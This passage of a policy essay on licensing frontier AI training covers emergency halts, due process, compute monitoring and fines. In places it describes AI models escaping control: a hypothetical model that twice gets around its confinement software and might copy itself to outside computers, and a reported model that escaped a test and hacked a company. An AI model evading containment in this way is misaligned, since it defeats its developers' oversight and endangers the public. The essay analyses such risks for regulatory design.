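| Application | A claim to approval, if the law says the agency "shall" approve qualified firms | Unsettled; the Supreme Court has not given applicants this right |
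| Approved run | A permit with an end date and conditions | Notice and a hearing before revocation, except in an emergency |
| Finished weights | Valuable property, but no automatic right to use or sell it | A hearing before an order to delete or surrender them |

A firm's spending doesn't by itself create a right to permission, but due process protects property the firm already owns, even if it took a risk in acquiring it. In *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), a Chinese-owned company had bought wind-farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon without first seeking federal clearance, and the President ordered it to sell them. The government argued that the company had knowingly taken the risk of such an order. The D.C. Circuit held that the company owned the projects and was still entitled to due process.

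Legislators should therefore state at each stage what an approval does not promise. If a training authorization expires when the run ends and expressly gives no right to internal use or release, the firm has little basis for claiming an entitlement at the next stage. Mark and Scher similarly warn that an indefinite license creates an indefinite entitlement.

Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), judges decide how much process a firm is due by weighing the firm's interest, the chance of a mistake that better procedures would avoid, and the burden on the government. Written notice, access to the test results and a hearing within days would probably be enough for an ordinary revocation. The hearing officer should not be the person who proposed the revocation.

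### Secret evidence and technical help

Some evidence against a run will be classified, perhaps an intercepted message about a plan to steal the weights. The FRONTIER Act requires the secretary to give the developer "all information" behind a provisional order at the hearing on that order, and that clause has no exception for classified material. Read literally, it would force the secretary either to expose the source or to leave out the best evidence.

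*Ralls* suggests a middle course. The company was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence, but not the classified evidence. Judges can read classified evidence in private, though they are reluctant to base decisions on it. In the TikTok case, the Supreme Court relied only on the public record, and Justice Gorsuch wrote separately that he was glad it hadn't used evidence withheld from the challengers.

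A licensing statute could require an unclassified summary of any classified evidence behind a refusal, and let lawyers with security clearances see the rest. The lawyers may miss a technical mistake, and they couldn't discuss the material with the firm's engineers, so a few engineers would need clearance too. If the government could provide neither a summary nor cleared access, the agency should have to justify the refusal on other evidence.

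Trade secrets are easier to handle because courts deal with them regularly. A judge can seal documents and limit access to outside lawyers and experts who promise not to work for competitors for a few years. These protections matter most when someone challenges an approval, because the file would describe the firm's methods in detail. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court treated trade secrets that a company gave a regulator as property, but rejected Monsanto's claim over data it submitted after the law had made clear how the regulator could use them. The licensing law should therefore specify from the start who may see an application.

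Judges will also need help understanding the file. Two of the judges who upheld the lead rule in *Ethyl* disagreed about how courts should review technical evidence. David Bazelon thought judges without scientific training were dangerously unreliable on such evidence and should concentrate on whether the agency had followed a fair and open procedure. Harold Leventhal thought they had to learn enough to tell whether the agency had reasoned sensibly. Bazelon later wrote the D.C. Circuit opinion that the Supreme Court reversed in *Baltimore Gas*.

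For AI, Leventhal's approach seems better but needs support. Suppose a firm forecasts that its model will pass 40% to 60% of a set of hacking tests at a checkpoint, but the model passes 75% and the agency ends the run. The firm says the test questions had leaked into the training data. A judge would need to understand that argument to tell whether the agency had answered it.

Federal trial courts can appoint an expert witness, whom both sides may question. They can also appoint a technical adviser, who explains the subject to the judge but gives no evidence. An adviser suits review of a license better because the court is supposed to work from the agency's file, but the adviser could end up quietly deciding the case.

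Since 2015, the court that approves foreign-intelligence surveillance has kept a list of outsiders eligible for security clearance who can advise it on difficult cases. Some may be technical experts. Congress could fund a similar list for AI and exclude anyone a developer has recently paid. The judge should question the adviser in writing, then give both sides a few days to correct the answers, through cleared representatives where necessary.

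## Stopping a run in an emergency

A firm can pass every review and still discover during training that its model is doing something nobody predicted. If the firm won't stop the run, the government needs to be able to stop it within days, before officials have assembled the kind of record that judges normally review.

The two most detailed proposals differ over whether a judge must approve a halt in advance. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would order the halt and judges could review it afterwards. Under a draft bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress, and that Politico published in October 2026, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge before it could stop a run.

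### How the secretary would stop a run

In the July text that Rep. Trahan's office published, Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act lets the secretary suspend or restrict a firm's development, internal use or release of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Development includes training, so the secretary could stop a run in progress.

The secretary can begin by issuing a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The firm normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary can skip both by explaining in writing why there is no time. The order takes effect when officials serve it on the firm. It must identify the model, describe the danger, and list the conditions that would end the restrictions.

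The secretary can stop some activities and allow others. An order could let reinforcement learning continue only on machines with no internet connection, or stop training but let testers examine the latest checkpoint. The second option would often be sensible, because the tests might show whether the danger is real.

After that, the bill sets a series of deadlines:

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
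| Firm asks for a hearing | 10 days after service of the order |
| Secretary holds the hearing and decides | 30 days after the request |
| Provisional order lapses | 45 days after service, or 7 days after the hearing decision if that is sooner |
| Final order lapses | 90 days after issue |
| Secretary answers a request to lift an order | 14 days after the request |

A final order requires a full written finding. If the department has published methods for judging such risks, the secretary must also apply them in a technical assessment. The secretary can renew the order any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that point.

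Under this timetable, one late decision by the secretary could let a dangerous run resume. The secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional one is in force, and only after deciding any hearing the firm has requested. If the firm requests one on the tenth day and the secretary takes the full 30 days to decide, five days remain to issue the final order. If the secretary misses that window, the provisional order lapses and a final order is no longer possible. The secretary can't then issue another provisional order unless the facts are materially different.

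The firm has reason to worry too. At the hearing, the secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, but the bill doesn't define "adequate", and the secretary makes the final decision. Except on certain constitutional claims, courts can't review a provisional order until the secretary issues a final one. A secretary who never issued a final order could therefore stop a run for 45 days without any judge examining the reasons.

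The Constitution allows the government to act before holding a hearing in a real emergency. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal officials halt a dangerous surface mine this way. But that law entitled the mine's operator to a decision on temporary relief within five days of asking for it. Thirty days is long by comparison, especially when the secretary who issued the order also reviews it.

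An order automatically covers any model the firm makes by modifying the restricted one, and later models trained substantially on its outputs. It doesn't clearly cover earlier checkpoints, because the firm didn't make those from the restricted model. A firm whose model became dangerous on day 30 might go back to the weights from day 20 and train again with the same methods. The secretary could prevent this by naming the earlier checkpoints in the order.

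### Closing the other routes

Section 8 would also be the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A firm could sue to block any other restriction imposed wholly or substantially for that reason. Rep. Trahan's office describes the clause as covering "any federal actor".

The clause depends on the government's stated reason, so officials could easily avoid it by saying that they were restricting a model to keep it from a foreign rival, or because of a danger that was serious but not imminent. The export-control order of June 2026 might survive on the first ground. Judges could question the stated reason, but they are usually reluctant to when officials cite national security.

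Under this clause, no other law authorizes such a restriction unless that law "expressly refers to this section". If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act and later created an agency to license training, the agency might be unable to suspend a license over an imminent catastrophe unless the licensing law mentioned section 8. The drafters of that law could prevent this by adding one sentence that refers to the section.

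### Anthropic's court-first draft

Anthropic (2026) first proposed a broader set of options in a June framework for firms that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The framework suggested that an agency could fine a firm, forbid further releases or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, legislators could make the agency sue for these remedies instead of imposing them itself. For imminent catastrophes, the framework suggested either fast-tracked lawsuits or provisional measures that would end after a set period unless a court upheld them.

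The October draft is stricter. According to Stanciuc, Commerce would have to petition a federal court and make the case itself. It would need to show that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) adds that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the independent evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft doesn't require the judge to consider the harm of *not* blocking it.

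The two bills differ mainly in who has to act first and how far the judge trusts the government's experts. The FRONTIER Act uses the same numbers for deaths and damage as the other bill. 陈 (2026), in *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*, an article on a Chinese business site, objects that no publicly disclosed AI incident has reached the draft's threshold. But the test under both bills is what a model threatens to do, so an incident that did little damage could still reveal a large enough risk.

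The draft apparently doesn't let the government stop training. Stanciuc describes a power to block a model's "release or use", and The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) gives the same scope. The June framework is also about deployment. Yet 陈 reports that the draft would bar other federal bodies from unilaterally halting a model's *development*, deployment or internal use. If both descriptions are right, other agencies couldn't halt a training run on their own, and Commerce would have no clear power to halt one either. Hashim also reports that the draft would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds.

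Commerce's one remaining argument would be that reinforcement learning counts as "use" because the firm runs the model on thousands of tasks. The argument is reasonable, but it wouldn't cover pretraining, so a legislature that wants the power to stop a run should write it explicitly into the statute.

### A warning on day 30

Suppose a very large developer plans to train a model for 75 days on 100,000 chips, twice as many as in the earlier example. The run passes 10^26 operations on its 29th day. On day 30, the firm's verifier warns Commerce that the model has twice got around the software that confines it and might soon copy itself to outside computers.

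With the original 50,000 chips, the run would have used only about 5.2 × 10^25 operations by day 30. Because the FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model in the past tense, the firm could argue that the secretary had no power over the run until day 58. The secretary could reply that the bill covers developers that have "initiated the training" of a frontier model, and that a power to suspend development makes little sense if it applies only to finished models. The secretary would probably win, but it would be better to settle the question before an emergency.

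The verifier must also explain how an escape could cause harm on the scale that both bills require, because an escape alone isn't enough.

Suppose the secretary takes two days to prepare a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act and serves it without notice. For the Anthropic draft, suppose the court's power does reach training, Commerce needs six days to write its petition, and a full hearing and decision take three weeks.

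| Day | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Verifier's warning reaches the secretary | Evaluator's warning reaches Commerce |
| 32 | Training stops | Training continues |
| 34 | Firm asks for a hearing | Training continues |
| 36 | Training remains stopped | Commerce files its petition |
| 38 | Training remains stopped | Training stops if the judge grants a quick temporary order |
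| 57 | Training remains stopped | Training stops if the judge waits for the full hearing |
| 64 | Deadline for the hearing decision; the secretary issues a final order and the firm sues | Order remains in force |
| 74 | Deadline for the court to set a schedule | Order remains in force |
| 75 | Original finishing date | Original finishing date |
| 154 | Final order lapses unless renewed | Depends on the judge's order |

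If the judge waits for the full hearing, the firm trains for 25 days longer than it would under the FRONTIER Act. In that time it performs about 8.6 × 10^25 operations, more than twice the total used to train Llama 3.1. If the judge grants a quick temporary order, the firm trains for only six days longer. The delay under a court-first law therefore depends largely on whether the law lets the judge act before hearing all the evidence.

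If the verifier was wrong, the judge might reject the petition under the draft, and the firm would lose no training time. The firm might have to wait until day 64 under the FRONTIER Act for the secretary to admit the mistake. At two to three dollars per chip-hour, 32 idle days would cost $154 million to $230 million.

The FRONTIER Act gives the firm a faster option. If the firm rebuilds the confinement software and asks on day 40 for the order to be lifted, the secretary must answer by day 54. This option is more useful to a firm that can fix the problem than to one that disputes there was a problem.

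The least visible outcome is that the secretary ignores the warning, as the FRONTIER Act allows, and the firm finishes the model on day 75.

### The kill switch bill and the Senate talks

Two other proposals let the government act first, at least in outline. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, days after an OpenAI model escaped a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. The company would also have to build in a way to shut the model down.

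Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency would write the rules on which companies, models and incidents the bill covers, and could include models in training or leave them out. A training run is also the easiest thing to shut down, since engineers already pause and restart them routinely. A required kill switch would matter more for a model that thousands of customers are using, but it would do little once a model had copied itself to computers that its developer doesn't control.

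The Senate negotiators had a less detailed plan to block the release of unsafe models. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that companies could challenge a decision in federal court, but that the negotiators hadn't settled how much power the government would have.

That question had also come up in July, when Newsquawk (*US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*) cited a Punchbowl report that disagreements with Anthropic had put a deal on hold. Anthropic wanted mandatory public disclosure of risks and objected to giving Commerce an ongoing injunction power. By September 11, senators were again divided over how far to go, according to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026). When the talks stalled later that month, Everett and Gold wrote that it was unclear whether the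 senators could even introduce a bill before the November election.

| Proposal | Who can order a halt | Does it reach training? | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | Yes | In House committee, under revision |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | Depends on later rules | Introduced July 23 |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Government, with details unsettled | Described as covering release | Talks stalled by September 29 |
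| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Apparently not | Anthropic promised revisions in October |

### How soon is "imminent"?

Suppose officials learn on day 30 that a criminal group is about to steal the weights and plans to use them in an attack a year later. The attack isn't imminent in the everyday sense, but the last good chance to prevent it is about to pass, because nobody can get stolen weights back. A test based on how soon people would get hurt would make the government wait until it could no longer help.

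Courts have sometimes read "imminent" more broadly. *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996) concerned a law about hazardous waste that presents an "imminent and substantial endangerment". The Supreme Court said the threat must exist now, although its effects may come later. On that reading, the planned theft would probably count.

The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Read literally, this covers a risk that is present today even if the disaster would be ten years away. A firm would argue that the definition can't make the word "imminent" meaningless. It could cite *Bond v. United States* (2014), in which prosecutors used a chemical-weapons law against a woman who spread irritating chemicals on a rival's door handle and mailbox. The Supreme Court refused to apply the law's broad definition literally, partly because nobody would ordinarily call what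 she used a chemical weapon.

Safety laws offer a better definition of an emergency, based on whether harm could occur before the ordinary procedure could prevent it. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, a court can act against a danger that could cause death or serious harm immediately or before normal enforcement could remove it. The Toxic Substances Control Act treats a chemical risk as imminent if injury is likely before an ordinary rule could prevent it.

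An AI law could define a risk as imminent if the chance to prevent the harm may pass before the agency can finish its ordinary process. The risk of a theft on day 40 would meet that test if an ordinary suspension took until day 60. The test would exclude a speculative danger that officials could deal with just as well next year.

### The argument over going to court first

Critics say that Anthropic's draft makes a dangerous model too hard to stop. Commerce would have to build its own case in a few days, about a model it may never have examined, and win without deference to its experts. The evidence might also be poor. Hashim reports that evaluators could certify themselves, with no licensing or federal standards, and that the developer would choose which one to hire.

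Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objects that the government should block the model first and argue afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. Mowshowitz also takes the risk of abuse seriously, and wants a formal procedure, rather than improvised restrictions, that firms can quickly challenge in court.

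Rough arithmetic shows why irreversibility matters. Suppose the verifier's warning is correct, and on each day of training the model has a 2% chance of escaping and causing $1 billion in damage. Over a 14-day wait for a judge, the chance of escape is about 25%, so the expected damage is about $250 million. Pausing the 100,000 chips for those 14 days costs $67 million to $101 million. Pausing first is therefore cheaper if the chance that the warning is correct is above about 27% to 41%, depending on the cost of the pause. If the damage would be $10 billion, that threshold falls to 3% to 4%.

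These figures are invented, and they leave out both what the firm loses if competitors overtake it and the danger of giving a politician the power to shut down a company. Anthropic worries most about that danger, and has reason to after its disputes with the administration.

In a reply that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, wrote that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, so courts should apply "a meaningful standard". The company wants courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with urgent workplace or chemical dangers. Cimino accepted that the bar can't be so high that nobody uses the power, and added that the draft doesn't replace export controls or the government's other national security powers.

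The last point is hard to reconcile with the reports that no other agency or official could suspend a model. Both could be true if the government could still use other powers on other grounds, as under the FRONTIER Act. But then a government that doubted it could win in court would be tempted to use export controls instead, exposing Anthropic to the kind of improvised order it wants to avoid.

The draft also falls short of Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which in June called for authority to block or deter deployment "beyond what exists in current law or in existing proposals in Congress". Hashim thinks the October draft might make it harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release.

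### What workplace law does

Workplace safety law is more favorable to the government than Anthropic's draft. Section 13 of the 1970 act lets the labor secretary ask a federal district court to stop work where there is an imminent danger, even to one worker. The judge can issue a temporary order before hearing from the employer, but the order can last no more than five days. The section doesn't require the judge to consider the employer's losses.

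Congress chose this design deliberately. As the Supreme Court recounted in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), earlier versions of the bill would have let officials close a dangerous workplace themselves, but opponents feared that officials would abuse the power.

That case also shows the weakness of going to court first. Two workers at an Ohio factory refused to step onto a wire screen high above the floor soon after a colleague had fallen through it to his death. Their employer sent them home without pay and reprimanded them. The Supreme Court upheld a rule protecting workers who refuse such a task when there is no time to get help from an inspector or a court. Workplace law can therefore allow some delay, because the people in danger can walk away while the judge decides. People whom an escaped AI model might harm can't walk away, and most wouldn't know about the danger.

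Labor officials seldom need a court order, because most employers fix the hazard or remove their workers once an inspector points it out. An AI firm might also stop voluntarily, since it doesn't want to lose control of its model. But abandoning a training run costs far more than fixing a workplace guardrail, so the government can't count on the same cooperation.

Congress requires a federal mine inspector who finds an imminent danger to order miners out at once, and the operator can contest the order afterwards. Coal-mine inspectors got this power in 1952, the year after an explosion in Illinois killed 119 miners. Both AI bills deal with accidents on that scale, so mining is the closer precedent.

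Chemical law, Cimino's other example, does require the government to go to court. But since 2016 the Toxic Substances Control Act has defined an imminent chemical hazard "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors". Anthropic's draft would instead require the judge to consider the developer's losses.

Another feature of workplace law worth copying is that a worker who may get hurt can ask a court to make the labor secretary seek an order if the secretary arbitrarily fails to do so. Employees of a Pennsylvania meatpacking plant tried this in July 2020 because they thought its COVID precautions were inadequate. The judge dismissed the case eight months later, ruling that workers could sue only after an inspector had found an imminent danger and the secretary had refused to act on it.

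Eight months would be too long to wait during a training run, but requiring an inspector's finding would suit AI fairly well. A verifier's warning could serve as the finding. The law could give the secretary two days to stop the run or explain in writing why not, and let the verifier ask a judge to review a refusal within a week.

### A short halt, then a judge

The two sides are closer than the October argument suggests. Anthropic's June framework included provisional measures that end unless a court upholds them, and Mowshowitz wants a halt that firms can quickly challenge. A statute could let the secretary stop a run immediately for ten days and require a judge's approval for a longer halt.

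In the example, training would stop on day 32, and the judge would have to decide by day 42. If the warning proved false, the halt would cost the firm $48 million to $72 million, less than a third of what the full 32 days would cost. A secretary who wanted to punish a company could still do some damage, but would soon have to defend the decision in public or, if the evidence was secret, before a judge in private. The law should also stop the secretary from issuing repeated ten-day orders on the same facts.

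At this stage, the judge should only have to find that the government has credible evidence of a serious danger and that a short delay would do less harm than letting the run continue. The judge shouldn't have to find that a catastrophe is more likely than not. Longer halts should require stronger evidence, because by then testers would have had time to examine the checkpoint.

Ten days is still very little time to investigate a model. At the first hearing, the judge would depend heavily on the verifier who raised the alarm and on access to the logs of what the model did. If the developer had chosen an unlicensed evaluator for its low price, the judge might have almost no evidence.

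## Making a private firm comply

A firm that trains without approval will probably do it in a known data center. Rahman (2026) points out in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that frontier-scale sites use too much land and power to hide, and that officials can track them through satellite images and the electricity grid. The 50,000 chips in the earlier example would draw roughly 70 megawatts, including servers and cooling. But a photograph of the building doesn't show which model the chips are training, or whether the agency approved it.

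### Registers and records

The agency learns which firms to watch through registration. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. The statement identifies the company and its offices, main owners and contacts. It doesn't cover data centers, chips or planned runs, so a registered firm could start an unapproved run without contradicting anything it had filed. Firms below the bill's spending and revenue thresholds don't have to register at all.

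Companies that rent out chips know more. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes proposals for cloud providers to check who their customers are, keep records and help enforce the rules, as banks do against money laundering. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, from the advocacy group ControlAI, goes further. It proposes a separate license for any data center above 10^17 operations a second, with duties to track hardware and check customers. About 100 of the chips in the example would reach that limit, and they would need 79 years to perform 10^26 operations. Such a low limit makes sense only against runs split among many small sites. For most data centers of that size, a brief registration form would be enough, and only clusters of several thousand chips would need to file full reports. The FRONTIER Act places no reporting duty on compute providers of any size.

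Auditors could check providers' reports. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests using allocation logs, bills and usage data to add up the operations each customer bought. A customer could still divide a run among several providers and stay below the reporting threshold at each. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś and colleagues, 2025) calls this "compute structuring" and warns that it will be hard to detect unless providers share information. A developer that owns its data center has no provider to report it, so the law should require the developer to file the same reports and have an outsider check them.

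A register of who owns each advanced chip would cover both rented and privately owned clusters. But it would miss smuggled chips, and someone would have to check that the listed chips are there. In 2026 prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro, a server manufacturer, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used non-working replica servers with copied labels and serial numbers to replace equipment that had already left. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to test whether machines work in addition to checking their labels.

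Inspectors also need a legal right to enter. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses entry, although they don't need evidence of a specific violation to get one. A licensing law could require firms to consent to inspection as a condition of approval, and let inspectors quickly get warrants to inspect firms that never applied.

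### Accounting for the chips' time

Even a thorough inspection only shows what is happening that day. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes compute accounting, which covers the time between inspections. The inspector estimates the total computation a firm's chips performed and compares it with the work the firm declared. If the declared work explains nearly all of it, too little computation remains for a large secret run. To check that the declared work took place, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends repeating part of it in a data center that both sides trust.

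A firm can leave a smaller share of its computing unaccounted for when the period is longer. Suppose a firm has 200,000 of the chips in the example. Over 60 days they can perform about 4.1 × 10^26 operations, so the firm must account for about three quarters of them to rule out a hidden run above 10^26. Over a year the chips can perform 2.5 × 10^27 operations, and a slow hidden run would need only 4% of those to reach 10^26. Failed jobs and abandoned experiments could easily leave that much unaccounted for.

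Electricity meters offer a check that doesn't rely on the firm's own logs. During training, thousands of chips repeat the same steps together, so the site's power demand rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested a method of finding that rhythm on simulated data centers. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs, with a 1% rate of false alarms. The best disguise tested hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the method still caught at least 87% of disguised runs. In small-scale experiments, training an equally good model with this disguise took 93% to 267% more computation.

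Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a monitor that measures the current flowing to real chips. It flagged at least 99.9% of the intervals that contained prohibited training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, each monitor would produce about 1,000 false alarms a year, so officials would need a quick second check. The monitor also needs an initial recording of permitted work for comparison. If the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the monitor can miss later training without any sign of a problem.

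Both methods distinguish training from the use of a finished model. This is useful at a site whose owner has declared no training. But a frontier developer trains something lawful almost every day, so its meters would show training whether or not the agency had approved a particular run.

The simplest evasion is therefore to finish an approved run and openly keep training the model, calling it fine-tuning. Another 20 days on the chips in the example would add about 3.5 × 10^25 operations, a third of the original run. The FRONTIER Act's definition counts later training, but an inspector would need records to add it up. A licensing law could require firms to log the starting weights, the operations used and the resulting weights for every large job. The approval should set one total for the model, including any operations another company used to train the starting weights, so that the total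 applies whatever the firm calls the job.

Splitting a run among many small sites is a more distant problem. Rahman estimates that reaching 10^26 operations while keeping every site below the strictest proposed reporting limit would take about $3.8 billion of hardware spread across thousands of sites. The resulting model would be only about as good as one trained conventionally with a fifth as many operations. The estimate extrapolates well beyond published experiments, and the cost may fall as the methods improve. A lower legal threshold would be much cheaper to evade. As a defense, Rahman recommends a chip register combined with inspections, ordinary intelligence work and whistleblowers.

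### Employees who report a run

A large training run involves many people. Suppose 50 employees know that a run is unapproved, and each has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them reports it is 64%. If protection from retaliation raised each person's chance to 5%, the overall chance would rise to 92%. In reality the chances are not independent, because one dismissal can deter the others from reporting.

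The Great American AI Act draft would protect only employees who report a violation of federal law. Bullock considers this a serious defect, because state laws already protect such reports and lawful AI development can also be dangerous. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would also cover an employee who tells the right agency about a "substantial and specific" danger. The narrower protection would become more useful under a licensing law, because training without approval would violate federal law. But it wouldn't help an engineer who believed an approved run had become dangerous.

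The July text of the FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower protection. It would let members of the public report safety incidents confidentially, but the Under Secretary, who must review developers' reports, could ignore those from the public.

Rewards for informants might also help, since an employee who reports the firm may risk valuable shares and a job. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases above $1 million. On a $900 million fine, that would be $90 million to $270 million.

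### What a fine has to outweigh

The largest civil fine in the FRONTIER Act is $10 million a day, for disobeying an emergency order. Suppose a licensing law set the same maximum for training without approval. A firm could then be fined up to $600 million for a 60-day run. If the law also fined the firm for each day it used the model, 30 days of use would raise the maximum to $900 million. With a 50% chance of paying that maximum, the firm's expected fine would be $450 million, and with a 25% chance it would be $225 million.

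Those sums are large compared with the $144 million to $216 million cost of the computation in the example. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's estimates through July 2026 to put the most expensive run so far in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. The development behind a run costs much more. Epoch AI estimated that only about $500 million of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024 went to the final training of models it released.

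A firm that intends to train the model anyway will weigh the fine against what it gains by not waiting for approval, rather than against the cost of training. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.95 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $184 million a day. A company of that size would take in $900 million in five days.

Revenue isn't profit. Anthropic made an operating loss that quarter, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts its spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion. So suppose that skipping the review puts a new model on sale 90 days sooner, and that a firm with Anthropic's revenue keeps half of the extra sales after costs:

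| Extra revenue over 90 days | Gain after costs | Chance of paying $900 million that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, or $829 million | $415 million | 46% |
| 10%, or $1.66 billion | $829 million | 92% |
| 20%, or $3.32 billion | $1.66 billion | None; even a certain fine is too small |

The percentages are guesses, and they don't account for damage to the firm's reputation or any lasting advantage from being first. Still, a fine several times the cost of the run could fail to deter a leading developer. If the firm in the second row had only a 50% chance of having to pay, the fine would have to exceed $1.66 billion, or about $18 million a day, to deter it.

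A fixed maximum also treats firms unevenly. A $900 million fine could bankrupt a small developer and so go unpaid. A maximum based on worldwide revenue, as in the European Union, adjusts to the size of the company. For a firm with little revenue but wealthy investors, the law could set the maximum at the greater of a share of revenue and a multiple of what the run cost.

The FRONTIER Act's smaller fines are much too low to enforce a training license. The Act fines developers up to $1 million a day for failing to report or to cooperate with a verifier. The fine for developing a frontier model without registering is $10,000 a day, about what the chips in the example cost every four to six minutes. The $1 million maximum covers violations of the same section, so the government could try to use it against unregistered developers, but a court would probably apply the $10,000 fine because it is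 specific to registration.

### Stopping the run and punishing individuals

An injunction, a court order to stop, binds a firm regardless of its wealth. Under the FRONTIER Act, once the Attorney General shows that somebody has violated an emergency order or is about to, the court must order compliance. The government doesn't have to prove irreparable harm, as it usually would. A licensing law could apply the same rule to unapproved training. If a firm ignores the injunction, the judge can punish its managers for contempt.

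Criminal penalties affect people who might not worry about a fine because shareholders would bear it. The bill allows up to ten years in prison for willfully violating an emergency order or directing someone else to. Prosecutors would have to prove intent beyond reasonable doubt, which would be difficult if the firm had an arguable reason to think its run was below the threshold. The law should reserve prison for people who knowingly start an unapproved run or falsify the records. It should deal with honest miscounts through civil fines, because engineers who fear prosecution over a mistake will tell inspectors less.

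The regulator that ControlAI proposes could revoke a developer's licenses and delete its systems. Revoking all of a major developer's licenses would cut off its customers, so officials might never do it, and the firm would know that. A six-month ban on starting another large run is a more believable threat.

Making a firm delete a model takes away what it gained from the violation. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, the company behind a photo app, delete models it had developed using customers' pictures. An AI agency could order the same for weights from an unapproved run, but it would struggle to prove that no copy survived. The firm may also have already used the weights to write code or generate data for its next model.

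Orders to compute suppliers can work within hours, because a cloud provider can cut off a customer's machines. Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order binds anyone who knows about it and acts "in concert or participation" with the developer. A provider that knowingly kept the run going could therefore face the $10 million daily fine itself. It might argue that renting out chips doesn't count as participation, so a licensing law should explicitly cover chip rental. Supplier orders are much weaker against a developer with its own data center, since they could stop only new chips and services. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes an even harder case, in which training is spread among many independent participants and a regulator has no single place to shut it down.

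### When a fine needs a jury

The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in many federal civil cases. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the SEC had imposed a penalty for securities fraud through an internal hearing. The Supreme Court held that the defendant was entitled to a jury, mainly because a civil penalty is a kind of punishment that courts of law traditionally imposed. The Court found further support in the claim's resemblance to ordinary fraud.

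The Court clarified the limits of that ruling in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.*, decided on June 4, 2026. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had ordered AT&T to pay $57 million and Verizon $47 million over their handling of customers' location data. The Court upheld the FCC's procedure 8–1 because the agency's orders don't legally oblige anyone to pay. A company can ignore an order without incurring interest or a further penalty. To collect the money, the Justice Department must sue within five years and prove the case from scratch, with a jury if the company wants one. The SEC, by contrast, could enforce its penalties immediately, for instance by taking part of a person's wages.

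An AI agency might be able to impose binding fines even after *Jarkesy*. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the Court has allowed agencies to decide some cases about statutory duties that have no counterpart in traditional common law. A duty to get approval before training looks more like those duties than like the fraud claims in *Jarkesy*. But the Court treated that exception cautiously in *Jarkesy*, so copying the FCC's procedure would be safer.

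The FCC can't hold an unpaid order against a company in its other proceedings, and the Court relied on this limit when it found the orders nonbinding. A similar limit would be awkward for an AI licensing agency, which would want to consider a firm's earlier violation when the firm next applied for approval. The Court's reasoning allows the agency to do so, since the FCC may consider the underlying facts if the company can contest them again. The agency could therefore refuse an application because the evidence shows that the firm trained without approval, but not merely because the agency once proposed a fine.

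A judge could order the firm to stop the training run within days and leave the fine for a later jury trial, because judges have traditionally issued injunctions without juries.

### Who investigates, charges and decides

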